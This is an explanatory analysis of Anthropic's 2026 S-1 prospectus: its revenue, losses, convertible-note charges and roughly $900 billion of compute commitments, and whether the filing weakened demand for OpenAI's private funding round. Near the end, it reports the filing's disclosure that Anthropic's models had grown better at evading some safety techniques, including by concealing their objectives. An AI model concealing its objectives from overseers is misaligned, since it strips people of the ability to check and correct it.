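# Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing and investor demand for OpenAI's funding round

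## The two companies and the question of cause

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them, Anthropic under the name Claude and OpenAI mainly through ChatGPT. Training and running these models takes a great deal of computing, and both companies have relied on outside investors to pay for it. In the last week of October 2026, both were seeking more investment. On 26 October, Anthropic published the prospectus for a listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange. On 30 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had lowered the target of its private funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion.

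The two events were four days apart, and seeing Anthropic's accounts may have made investors think less of OpenAI. The press details collected in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) give some reason for caution about this explanation. Some investors had reduced their commitments while AI shares were falling. OpenAI had also lowered the valuation it was asking for from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion the week before, so the publication of Anthropic's prospectus cannot have caused that cut.

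### Public offerings and private rounds

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before selling shares in the United States, the company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The usual form is the S-1, which contains the company's accounts, a description of its business and a long list of risks. Williams (2026) read all 421 pages of Anthropic's S-1 for *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. In *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages on risk in the filing.

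An outside accounting firm audits the annual accounts in an S-1, but figures for part of a year, such as Anthropic's for the six months to June, usually get only a lighter review. SEC staff read the drafts and ask questions until the disclosure satisfies them, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. If the document contains a material error or leaves out something important, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. This liability is a major reason to trust a number in an S-1 more than the same number in a slide deck.

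A company can go through much of the SEC's review in private by submitting a confidential draft, but it must publish the document before it starts marketing the shares. The first public version often has blanks. Anthropic's gave no price range, number of shares or third-quarter revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). The price is set later, after the banks (22 here, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) have collected orders and seen how much demand there is at each price. When trading begins, anyone with a brokerage account can buy, and the price moves by the minute. Getting shares at the offering price is harder for small investors, who depend on what the company sets aside for them. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

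In a private funding round, a company sells new shares to investors it chooses. US law exempts such sales from registration when the buyers are mainly institutions and wealthy individuals, on the theory that they can protect their own interests. The company does not have to publish its accounts. It shows figures confidentially to prospective investors, who do their own checking, and fraud law still applies to those figures. The company negotiates the price with one or a few lead investors, and the others accept it or do not invest. That price stands until the next deal, even if the business changes in the meantime.

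This makes weak demand easier to see for a listed share than for a private round. A listed share's price falls publicly when demand drops, whereas a private company may lower the valuation, shrink the round or keep it open longer, and outsiders learn of this mainly from people who talk to reporters. For example, unnamed people told the Financial Times about OpenAI's cut to its funding target, and CNBC confirmed it the next day, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

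A private round can also close in stages, with one group of investors signing at the first close while the round stays open to others. OpenAI had set a deadline of 30 October for investors to commit, and the Financial Times expected the first close to bring in less than $20 billion.

### The companies before October

OpenAI had closed its previous round on 31 March, announcing $122 billion of committed capital (OpenAI, 2026). The round valued the company at $730 billion before the new investment (pre-money) and $852 billion including it (post-money). Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank anchored the round. OpenAI also took money from individuals through banks for the first time, raising more than $3 billion that way.

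Much of the $122 billion in that announcement was committed but not yet paid. The Information pointed out at the time that Amazon, which accounted for $50 billion, was putting up only $15 billion at first, with the rest depending on factors such as when OpenAI went public. SoftBank, which accounted for another $30 billion, was to pay in three parts by October. Those two investors made up about two thirds of the round. The delay in receiving the money may help explain why OpenAI was talking to investors again by September.

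On 28 May, two months after OpenAI's March round, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion ($900 billion pre-money), which gave it a higher valuation than OpenAI's. Three of the four lead investors, Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer and Sequoia Capital, had also invested in OpenAI's round.

Some valuations in the press are instead fully diluted, which means they multiply the share price by all the shares that would exist if every option and convertible security turned into stock. A fully diluted valuation can be much higher than one based only on existing shares if the company pays its staff partly in options or has borrowed through notes that convert into shares.

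Both companies also reported revenue with their rounds. OpenAI reported $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized, and Anthropic reported a run rate above $47 billion. Annualized revenue, also called run rate, is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. The revenue multiple, which is valuation divided by annualized revenue, was about 35 for OpenAI in March and about 20 for Anthropic in May.

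The comparison is rough because the dates differ and a run rate assumes that the latest month's revenue will repeat. The two companies may also count sales through partners differently. Gross revenue includes everything a customer pays through, for example, Amazon's cloud marketplace, while net revenue leaves out Amazon's share. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such marketplaces, so the choice of method matters. Still, the gap was wide, and anyone could have calculated it in May from the companies' own announcements. Investors already appeared to be paying much more for a dollar of OpenAI's revenue than for a dollar of Anthropic's.

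On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. A week later OpenAI disclosed its own confidential filing, saying it expected the news to leak anyway, RTTNews reported. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026), OpenAI said "it may be a while" before it listed, because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By mid-September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the listing to 2027 and said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. At the start of October, Anthropic was therefore weeks away from listing, while OpenAI still had a private round to fill.

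### How new Anthropic's accounts were

According to Nolan, the S-1 provided "the first detailed look" at Anthropic's finances. The broader claim that no frontier lab (a developer of the most capable AI models) had ever made its financial records public needs qualifying.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had partly done so already. It completed a merger with xAI, Musk's AI developer, in February 2026. It published its own S-1 on 20 May, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026), and its shares began trading in June. The filing reported xAI within a segment that, in the venture investor Tunguz's breakdown, also included the advertising and subscription business of the social network X. The segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that it lost $6.4 billion that year and another $2.5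 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) put its revenue for that quarter at $818 million. These totals show an AI business that was losing money fast, but not how much revenue came from selling AI models, which a comparison with OpenAI would need.

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had already listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* called them the first two pure-play AI companies in the world to go public. Both do little besides build and sell models. Zhipu's prospectus showed a net loss of $329 million on revenue of $27.3 million for the first half of 2025, and Caixin Global (2025) reported that its share price valued it at $6.7 billion. Osawa, a reporter at The Information, thought the two filings showed the hardship of smaller AI firms with no older business to support them. Whether Zhipu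 and MiniMax count as frontier labs depends on the definition, but both were small. MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $116.6 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, while Anthropic's was about 140 times as large.

Anthropic's S-1 was the first public filing of full accounts by a leading standalone American model developer. Google and Meta are also listed companies, but they report their AI work within far larger businesses.

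Much of the public filing's content had been reported a month earlier. On 29 September several outlets covered a leaked draft, in articles including Nolan's *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026). Citing Reuters, Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) reported a loss of $42 billion for 2025, most of it an accounting charge, and $518 billion of computing contracts that Anthropic largely could not cancel. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revenue of $11.5 billion in a single quarter, within about 1% of the second-quarter figure in the public filing.

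An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. A net loss also includes other items, and most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from a fair-value charge. When securities that a company has issued, such as convertible notes, rise in value, the company may have to record the increase as a loss, although it pays out no cash. Spending commitments are future payments that a company has contracted to make, here mostly for computing, and it owes some of them whether or not it uses the capacity. They are not part of the loss for the year in which the company signs the contract.

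The leak makes it harder to date any effect of Anthropic's figures on demand for OpenAI's round. An investor inclined to think less of OpenAI after seeing those figures could have started to do so on 29 September. The S-1 added detail, completeness and legal weight a month later. Funds with money in both companies, such as Sequoia, had probably seen private figures from each well before either date, so they would have learned less from the filing than the public did.

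### Four explanations

OpenAI's difficulty was relative, since it was still seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, nearly 50% higher than in March. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December, with the round still open, that investor interest had fallen short of the company's expectations. A day later, Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) described backers who were worried about the price. There are at least four possible reasons for the weaker demand, and they could all be partly true.

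Anthropic's filing may have made OpenAI look worse to investors by comparison. If so, demand for OpenAI's round should have weakened after investors saw Anthropic's figures, whether in late September or late October, and those who pulled back should cite the figures among their reasons.

Anthropic's IPO may also have competed with OpenAI's round for the same money. A fund that limits its AI holdings has to choose between the two companies, even if it thinks well of OpenAI. People familiar with the listing told The Wall Street Journal that it could raise $100 billion or more, several times what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI hoped to close its round first because the two companies draw on similar investors. The competition would probably be strongest among funds that back both companies, and would probably ease once Anthropic's shares were trading in mid-November.

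A third possibility is that OpenAI's own figures put investors off. If so, investors who had seen those figures should have been reluctant before 26 October, and should have stayed reluctant even if markets recovered.

A general fall in AI shares may instead have weakened demand for OpenAI's round. On 30 October the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record close of 6 October. If the market was the main cause, other AI companies raising money that autumn, including Anthropic, should have met the same resistance, and interest in OpenAI's round should have picked up when prices did.

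Timing alone cannot show whether the filing affected demand for OpenAI's round, because the filing, a sharp fall in the market and OpenAI's deadline all came within five days. The two hardest causes to separate are the comparison with Anthropic and doubts about OpenAI's own figures. Investors who find OpenAI's losses too large or its growth too slow are judging them against some benchmark, and from 26 October the most detailed one available was Anthropic's S-1.

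## Anthropic's revenue, costs and losses in the filing

Anthropic's S-1 reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. An investor using the accounts as a benchmark for OpenAI would conclude from the operating loss that a leading model developer can nearly cover the cost of running its business, but from the net loss that it loses about $5 for every dollar of revenue.

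### Revenue and operating costs

Anthropic's revenue for the six months to 30 June 2026 was $16.286 billion, 14 times the $1.163 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Spending on computing and infrastructure rose less than fourfold, from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion. Anthropic therefore spent 55 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, down from about $2 in the first half of 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found that the quarterly ratio fell from $2.51 in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

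Anthropic's sales grew much faster than its largest cost. This is probably the most useful trend in the accounts for anyone considering an investment in a model developer, because every answer a model gives uses computing, and a company could therefore lose more as it sells more.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that personnel cost another $3.15 billion, and sales, marketing and partnerships $3.17 billion. That leaves about $1.7 billion of other operating costs in a total of roughly $17 billion. The operating loss was 4% of revenue. A year earlier, it was $2.14 billion, nearly twice that year's revenue.

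### Adjusted income and cash

Anthropic also reported adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, a margin of 10%. Companies can publish adjusted figures alongside the standard ones, and they choose what to exclude. Anthropic excluded staff pay in stock and non-cash charitable contributions. These must have totaled about $2.3 billion, the difference between the operating loss and the adjusted income. Dina also lists the charges on convertible notes among the exclusions, but those are counted after operating income or loss is calculated, so they affect neither figure.

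Leaving out stock pay makes sense when measuring how fast a company is using up its cash. But stock pay is still a cost to shareholders, because each new share reduces existing shareholders' stakes, and Anthropic would presumably have to pay its staff more cash if it stopped issuing stock. The operating loss is the safer figure to compare with OpenAI's, unless both companies' adjusted figures leave out the same things.

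Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in the half, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Stock pay and the donations explain about half of the $4.6 billion gap between this inflow and the operating loss. According to Franzen, the company attributed the improvement partly to the timing of customers' payments and its own payments to suppliers. For example, paying a June computing bill in July moves that outflow from the first half to the second. Doubling the $3.93 billion would therefore be an unreliable way to estimate the full year.

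Tully (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that free cash flow was about $3.45 billion after capital spending of $482 million. Tully was surprised that capital spending was so low. Anthropic had mostly rented its computing, but it was starting to buy chips for some data centers, so capital spending is likely to rise.

Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, little of which came from customers. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of the year, more than 30 times the free cash flow. Anthropic did not need the IPO to keep operating that autumn, though it faced much larger computing bills later.

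### From the operating loss to the net loss

Two accounting charges make up nearly all of the difference between the operating loss and the net loss.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Operating loss | −0.69 |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.39 |
| Other expense, from note purchase agreements with Google and Amazon | −8.8 |
| Remaining items, inferred from the total | +1.1 |
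| **Net loss** | **−80.75** |

The first three lines, the ones most press summaries give, add up to almost $81.9 billion. That is about $1.1 billion more than the net loss, so Anthropic must have had other income, probably interest on its cash.

The largest line covers convertible notes, certain derivatives and simple agreements for future equity, under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. A rising valuation can cause losses on these instruments. Suppose a company borrows $100 million by selling a note that the holder can exchange for 10 million shares, when the shares are worth $10 each. A year later, new investors pay $40 a share. The holder could now exchange the note for shares worth $400 million, so the note is worth about $400 million. If the company carries the note at its current value, it has to raise the debt on its balance sheet to $400 million and record the $300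 million increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash and its business may have had an excellent year. If the share price then fell to $30, the company would record a gain of $100 million.

The loss reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company. At $40 a share, the company could have raised its $100 million by selling 2.5 million shares, but it has promised the noteholder 10 million. The extra 7.5 million shares are worth $300 million. An investor who values the company on a fully diluted basis has already counted those shares, so also treating the charge as an ongoing expense would count the same cost twice. The charges stop once the notes convert into shares.

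A note purchase agreement works similarly. An investor agrees to buy notes later on terms set now. If the notes become worth more than the agreed price, the company records the difference as a loss.

Some adjusted versions of the net loss remove only part of this. The Information subtracted the $72.4 billion and got a loss of about $8.4 billion, Parekh reported, but that figure still includes the charge on the agreements with Google and Amazon. Franzen found a noncash item of nearly the same size as that charge, $8.72 billion, in the cash-flow statement. Without the $72.4 billion and the charge on the agreements, Anthropic would have made a net profit of about $0.4 billion for the half, with its other income exceeding the operating loss.

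Anthropic's net loss is also a poor benchmark for OpenAI because a difference between the two companies' net losses would largely reflect how they had raised money and how much their valuations had risen. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was nearly three times its operating loss, according to leaked figures set out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

### The third quarter

On 2 November, Anthropic added its accounts for July to September in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue for those months was $16.956 billion, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the first-half totals gives the first-quarter figures.

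| 2026 | First quarter (derived) | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the quarter before | about 130% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $6.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

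The first-half operating loss combined a large first-quarter loss with a second-quarter operating profit, Anthropic's first in the period the S-1 covered. An investor reading the S-1 in late October would have seen a company that had just become profitable at the operating level, but a week later would have seen it make a loss again.

Revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Still, the third quarter's 47% growth was about as fast as Anthropic's growth at the end of 2025, when its quarterly revenue was only about $2 billion, so the second quarter may have been the exception. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and suggested that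 competitors' own price cuts may have prompted this.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the operating loss. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The effect of the short-term computing is harder to work out, because the $5.0 billion includes what Anthropic would have paid for the same capacity under longer contracts.

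Whether the third quarter was a setback therefore depends on which costs one expects to recur. The donation charges have little to do with the economics of selling models. The expensive computing is more relevant because it suggests that demand, or Anthropic's own research, had outgrown the capacity the company had booked. Adjusted operating income, which excludes the donations but includes the computing, rose from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion, though the margin shrank.

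The quarter's net loss was $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributed $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months to the accounting charge, which implies a charge of roughly $22 billion in the third quarter.

### What investors knew by 30 October

The third-quarter accounts came out three days after the Financial Times reported OpenAI's lower target, so they cannot have contributed to that cut. By 30 October investors had the first-half accounts, including the second-quarter profit, and an outline of the third quarter. *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in mid-October that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of an 11%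 adjusted operating margin. The filed figures were somewhat higher, at $16.96 billion and 15%.

Some people suspected Anthropic of leaving the third quarter out of the S-1 to hide it. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, since the company filed only 26 days after the quarter ended and needed longer to prepare accounts to the required standard. Azhar (2026) had hinted at the coming loss on 27 October, writing in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that payments to Anthropic's foundation might push the company into a marginal loss for the quarter. Investors still did not know the size of the operating loss, the cost of the short-term computing or the effect of the price cuts.

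Attentive investors had also been expecting a second-quarter profit for almost five months before the S-1. Around the time of the confidential filing in June, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the quarter. The actual profit in the S-1 was higher, at $974 million.

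They had also already seen growth slow. Parekh noted on 28 October that some investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from $2 trillion earlier. If a comparison with Anthropic hurt OpenAI's round that week, it did so even though investors were becoming less enthusiastic about Anthropic.

### Customers and usage-based revenue

More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 of revenue in the 12 months to 30 September, up from about 950 a year before. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. The October version of the S-1 already included these counts.

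Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Many software companies would be pleased with 120%. Many of Anthropic's customers were just starting to use AI for coding and other work during that year, so they are unlikely to increase their spending ninefold again.

Revenue was fairly concentrated despite the number of customers. Dina reported that the five largest supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of revenue in that period, or as much as $2.3 billion, came from customers who had broken its usage policy or terms. It could lose some of that revenue by enforcing its rules.

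Usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue. These customers pay according to how much work the model does, and many have made no long-term commitment. This pricing helps explain how revenue could more than double in three months, since a customer who finds a new use for Claude can increase spending immediately without negotiating a new contract. Spending can fall just as quickly if a competitor releases a better or cheaper model.

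Anthropic's revenue also depends on frequent new releases. According to Azhar, more than 80% of it came from models six months old or newer. Mowshowitz linked the weaker third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models had lost ground in practical quality and OpenAI's Astra had impressed users. A seasonal dip in use may also have contributed. If Mowshowitz is right about the models, some investors could have read the slowdown as good news for OpenAI.

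### What the accounts leave open

The audited accounts in Anthropic's S-1 end in December 2025. Revenue was $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025. The first nine months of 2026 account for 87% of all revenue reported since the start of 2023, and the accounts for those months are unaudited, as Rijo notes. They include the second-quarter profit, which did most to change how the company was viewed. The customer counts, retention rate and adjusted margins are the company's own measures, not part of the standard financial statements.

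Even accurate accounts could not show whether demand will last. Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly. It has committed to paying for computing for years to come, while most of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Azhar thought the S-1 proved that Anthropic was a real business with satisfied customers, but left open whether it could grow fast enough to pay for the computing it had promised to buy.

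The accounts are even weaker evidence about OpenAI. Anthropic's growth is bad news for OpenAI if the new revenue came from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, but it points to a bigger market for both companies if the revenue came from companies that had never bought AI models before. Some may have come from each group, and total revenue does not show how much.

Anthropic's margins are similarly ambiguous. An investor could conclude that OpenAI should be closer to breaking even, or that selling models is more profitable than it had seemed and OpenAI will reach similar margins. Parekh saw an opportunity for OpenAI, which could now use its competitor's margins to set its own prices. Choosing between these interpretations requires OpenAI's operating results for the same months, with sales through cloud partners counted the same way.

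## Anthropic's spending commitments and disclosed risks

In its first public S-1, Anthropic wrote that it had committed to spend "more than" a sum it left blank for a later amendment, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Reporters and analysts therefore worked out their own totals in the last week of October, ranging from $475 billion to about $800 billion. On 2 November Anthropic filled in the blank with about $895.4 billion, as Rijo reported. It raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing and supporting infrastructure.

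### Why the totals differ

Anthropic has mainly committed to buying minimum amounts of things such as cloud computing (purchase commitments) and to renting particular chips or buildings (leases). At the end of June, it had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. New or amended agreements after June added about $245 billion. These figures sum to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warned that the filing's measures overlap, so the true total at that point was probably lower. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion on 28 October.

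The lower totals leave out some of these contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of contracts with various providers to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs (Google's AI chips) between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic had left that estimate out of its table of commitments. Kahn's $750 billion may also include it, since $475 billion, $150 billion and a $125.2 billion chip lease add up to $750.2 billion.

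Forlini dated the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but figures from Global Data Center Hub show only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of unstarted leases on that date.

The $895.4 billion covers both purchases and leases, including contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September. Most of the increase over the October totals probably reflects this wider count, but some of it was new. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week. If the November total also leaves out the TPU estimate, Anthropic plans to spend more than $1 trillion.

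When the Financial Times reported OpenAI's lower target on 30 October, investors had the separate amounts in the S-1 but not the official total. The $518 billion figure in the leaked draft had been available for a month before that.

### The largest contracts

Contracts with four suppliers of cloud computing account for almost $400 billion.

| Supplier or contract | Amount | Period | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
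| Google | $121.3 billion | within a range of 1 to 20 years for all purchases | minimum, owed even if unused |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | through 2029 | either side could leave the first contract at 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | as for Google | minimum, owed even if unused |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | as for Google | minimum, owed even if unused |
| Chip lease | $125.2 billion | five years | rent, excluding interest |
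| TPU capacity | $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | estimate, outside the table of commitments |

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it must pay at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so a data center that opens a year late also delays payment.

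The SpaceX figure is less firm. The first contract was for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice, as inter.capital's *meet the father of claude* reported before the S-1 came out. If the later SpaceX contracts have the same clause, Anthropic could drop most of the $120.5 billion fairly cheaply, but SpaceX could also take the capacity back when Anthropic badly needed it.

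### Fixed bills and flexible customers

Cloud providers and landlords want long commitments with minimum payments because they have to pay for buildings, power and chips before they can rent them out.

Most of Anthropic's customers have not made similar spending commitments. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which is revenue from signed contracts that it has yet to earn. This was about 4% of its purchase commitments at that date. Kahn reported that Anthropic was trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts that set minimum spending in return for lower prices. Those contracts would make revenue safer but reduce margins.

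A drop in use would therefore cut revenue without cutting costs much. If customers had bought a fifth less in the second quarter and every cost had stayed the same, Anthropic's operating profit of about $1 billion would have become a loss of about $1.3 billion.

A technology company with falling sales can often cut research spending, but long contracts make this harder too, because canceling a training run saves little if the company still has to pay for the chips. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half, according to Kahn, so most of its $8.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure must have gone to other things, mainly developing new models.

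### What happens if revenue stalls

The $895 billion is about 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, but this compares one year of revenue with bills that run to 2045. The multiple was about the same at the end of 2025, when purchase commitments and unstarted leases totaled about $105 billion, although Anthropic may have counted the two totals slightly differently.

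Anthropic expected to owe $69.8 billion in the 12 months after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). The amendment of 10 November raised this to $70.7 billion and put the total due by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. Nearly all of the remaining commitments fall between 2031 and 2045. The table compares these payments with revenue held at its third-quarter level.

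| Period | Committed payments per year | Share of $67.8 billion revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 104% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 (average) | about $117 billion | 173% |
| 2031 to 2045 (average) | about $30 billion | 44% |

Staff, marketing and other costs would add about $16 billion a year if they continue at the first-half rate. Anthropic would then be short by about $19 billion in the first year and $65 billion a year after that. The $131.7 billion it held in June would run out around the middle of 2029. The IPO would add roughly another year, since Anthropic stood to raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees at the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These estimates are rough because some of the $16 billion is stock pay, which uses no cash, and the calculation ignores loans from suppliers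 and any contracts Anthropic has yet to sign.

Anthropic's revenue had just risen 47% in three months, so zero growth is a pessimistic assumption. Revenue of about $133 billion a year, twice the annualized third-quarter rate, would cover the average bill through 2030 plus the other costs. Anthropic would reach that level in under six months if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace. The commitments therefore look affordable if revenue doubles by about 2028 and stays there. A fall in demand or prices after the bills have risen would be much more dangerous than slow growth now.

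### The $125.2 billion chip lease

Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and placing them in data centers that other companies run for it, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Forlini reported that one five-year lease requires $125.2 billion in rent, or about $25 billion a year, which is more than a third of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The chips are probably TPUs, which Broadcom makes with Google, since Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom also run for five years.

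Broadcom is also lending Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The loans carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. At that rate, each dollar borrowed grows to a debt of about $1.54 in five years, so Anthropic needs less cash early in the lease but more later.

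Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic could also lose some of that money in a year of poor sales, just when it needs it.

Owing rent and loans to connected companies also creates a risk that one default will trigger others. Large leases and loans often contain cross-default clauses, which treat a missed payment on one contract as a default on another. If such clauses linked Anthropic's contracts and it missed a rent payment, the owner of the chips might be able to take them back and demand the remaining rent, and lenders could demand immediate repayment. With fewer chips, Anthropic would serve fewer customers and have less revenue for its cloud bills. It might then fail because several years of bills came due together, even if it could have paid each one on its original date.

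### The case for committing early

Anthropic's main defense of its spending commitments is that it has repeatedly had too little computing capacity. In passages quoted by Global Data Center Hub, the company says customer demand consistently exceeds its capacity and admits it has underestimated its needs in the past. It has to order computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Its use of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter supports this argument.

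Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company could lose customers to competitors if it had too little capacity, and might not earn enough to pay for its capacity if it had too much. He said Anthropic planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. Even if the forecasts are good, that leaves about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse than planned. Anthropic has signed most of its commitments since then, and an outside investor cannot check whether it kept to the same rule.

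Anthropic keeps some flexibility by booking buildings first and choosing most of the chips later. However, some of its power and data center contracts last 20 years, far longer than a chip lease. They include annual price increases and uncapped fuel costs that Anthropic must cover, so the final bill could exceed the announced total. Anthropic might be able to rent out spare capacity if its contracts allow it, but it is most likely to have spare capacity when other AI companies do too, and then the rent would be low.

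### Which risks apply to OpenAI

OpenAI has the same basic problem if it buys computing on long contracts and sells to customers who can leave. Its revenue may be less sensitive to changes in use, because a ChatGPT subscriber who asks fewer questions one month still pays the same price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) argued that business resistance to AI costs would hurt every AI lab, but could hurt Anthropic more because it depended more on business customers. The size and dates of Anthropic's bills do not apply to OpenAI. An investor in OpenAI's private round could ask to see its contracts, and so had little reason to estimate them from Anthropic's.

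Anthropic's contracts may leave less computing capacity for OpenAI or raise the price OpenAI pays for it, because both companies need chips and power that are in short supply.

Dependence on a few large technology companies is another risk for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. OpenAI has similar ties, and Amazon and Nvidia anchored its March funding round. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024 and ordered both companies to provide information. Regulators could make it harder for either company to raise money from its suppliers.

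Of the risks Anthropic disclosed, the risk of a catastrophe probably applies most fully to OpenAI too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. OpenAI sells models of similar ability, so its investors should allow for a similar small chance of losing everything. That chance is hard to reflect in a share price because nobody has good data on how likely such an incident is.

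The November amendment added that Anthropic might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more dangerous models. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules delayed a release, the delay could be costly, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. OpenAI would face the same delay only if its own rules or a new law required it.

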